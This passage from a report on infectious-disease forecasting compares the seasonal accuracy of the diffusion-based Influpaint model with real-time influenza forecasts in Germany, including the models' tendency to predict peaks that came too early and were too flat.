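Another entry's results suggest that a better method can matter more than fresh data. Influpaint, the subject of *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026), treats the coming weeks as the missing part of a picture and fills them in with an image-generating technique. In 2022–23 it ranked ninth of 17, and its 50% intervals contained only 36% of the reports. In 2023–24 it ranked 20th of 27 on relative WIS, with a score of 1.10, which is worse than the baseline, and its 90% intervals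 contained 72% of the reports. In 2024–25 it was among the top models. It had new data every week in all three seasons, and its developers say it improved because their algorithm had matured.

### Peaks too early and too flat in Germany

Schienle reports that the German real-time forecasts for the winter of 2024–25 were well calibrated overall and that most models beat simple benchmarks. When the evaluation included forecasts for separate age groups, most of the differences from a baseline that repeats the last value were statistically significant. The combined forecast was among the best but, unlike in earlier projects of this kind, did not consistently beat the individual models.

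Forecasts were again weakest around the peak. Many models predicted a curve that was too flat and turned down too soon. For severe acute respiratory infections, they predicted that hospital admissions would start falling in late January, but the decline began in mid-February. The error went the other way in England's Omicron wave, where the projected peak was far too high. A model can match the reports up to today, and may forecast the next week well, whether it overestimates or underestimates how long growth will last.
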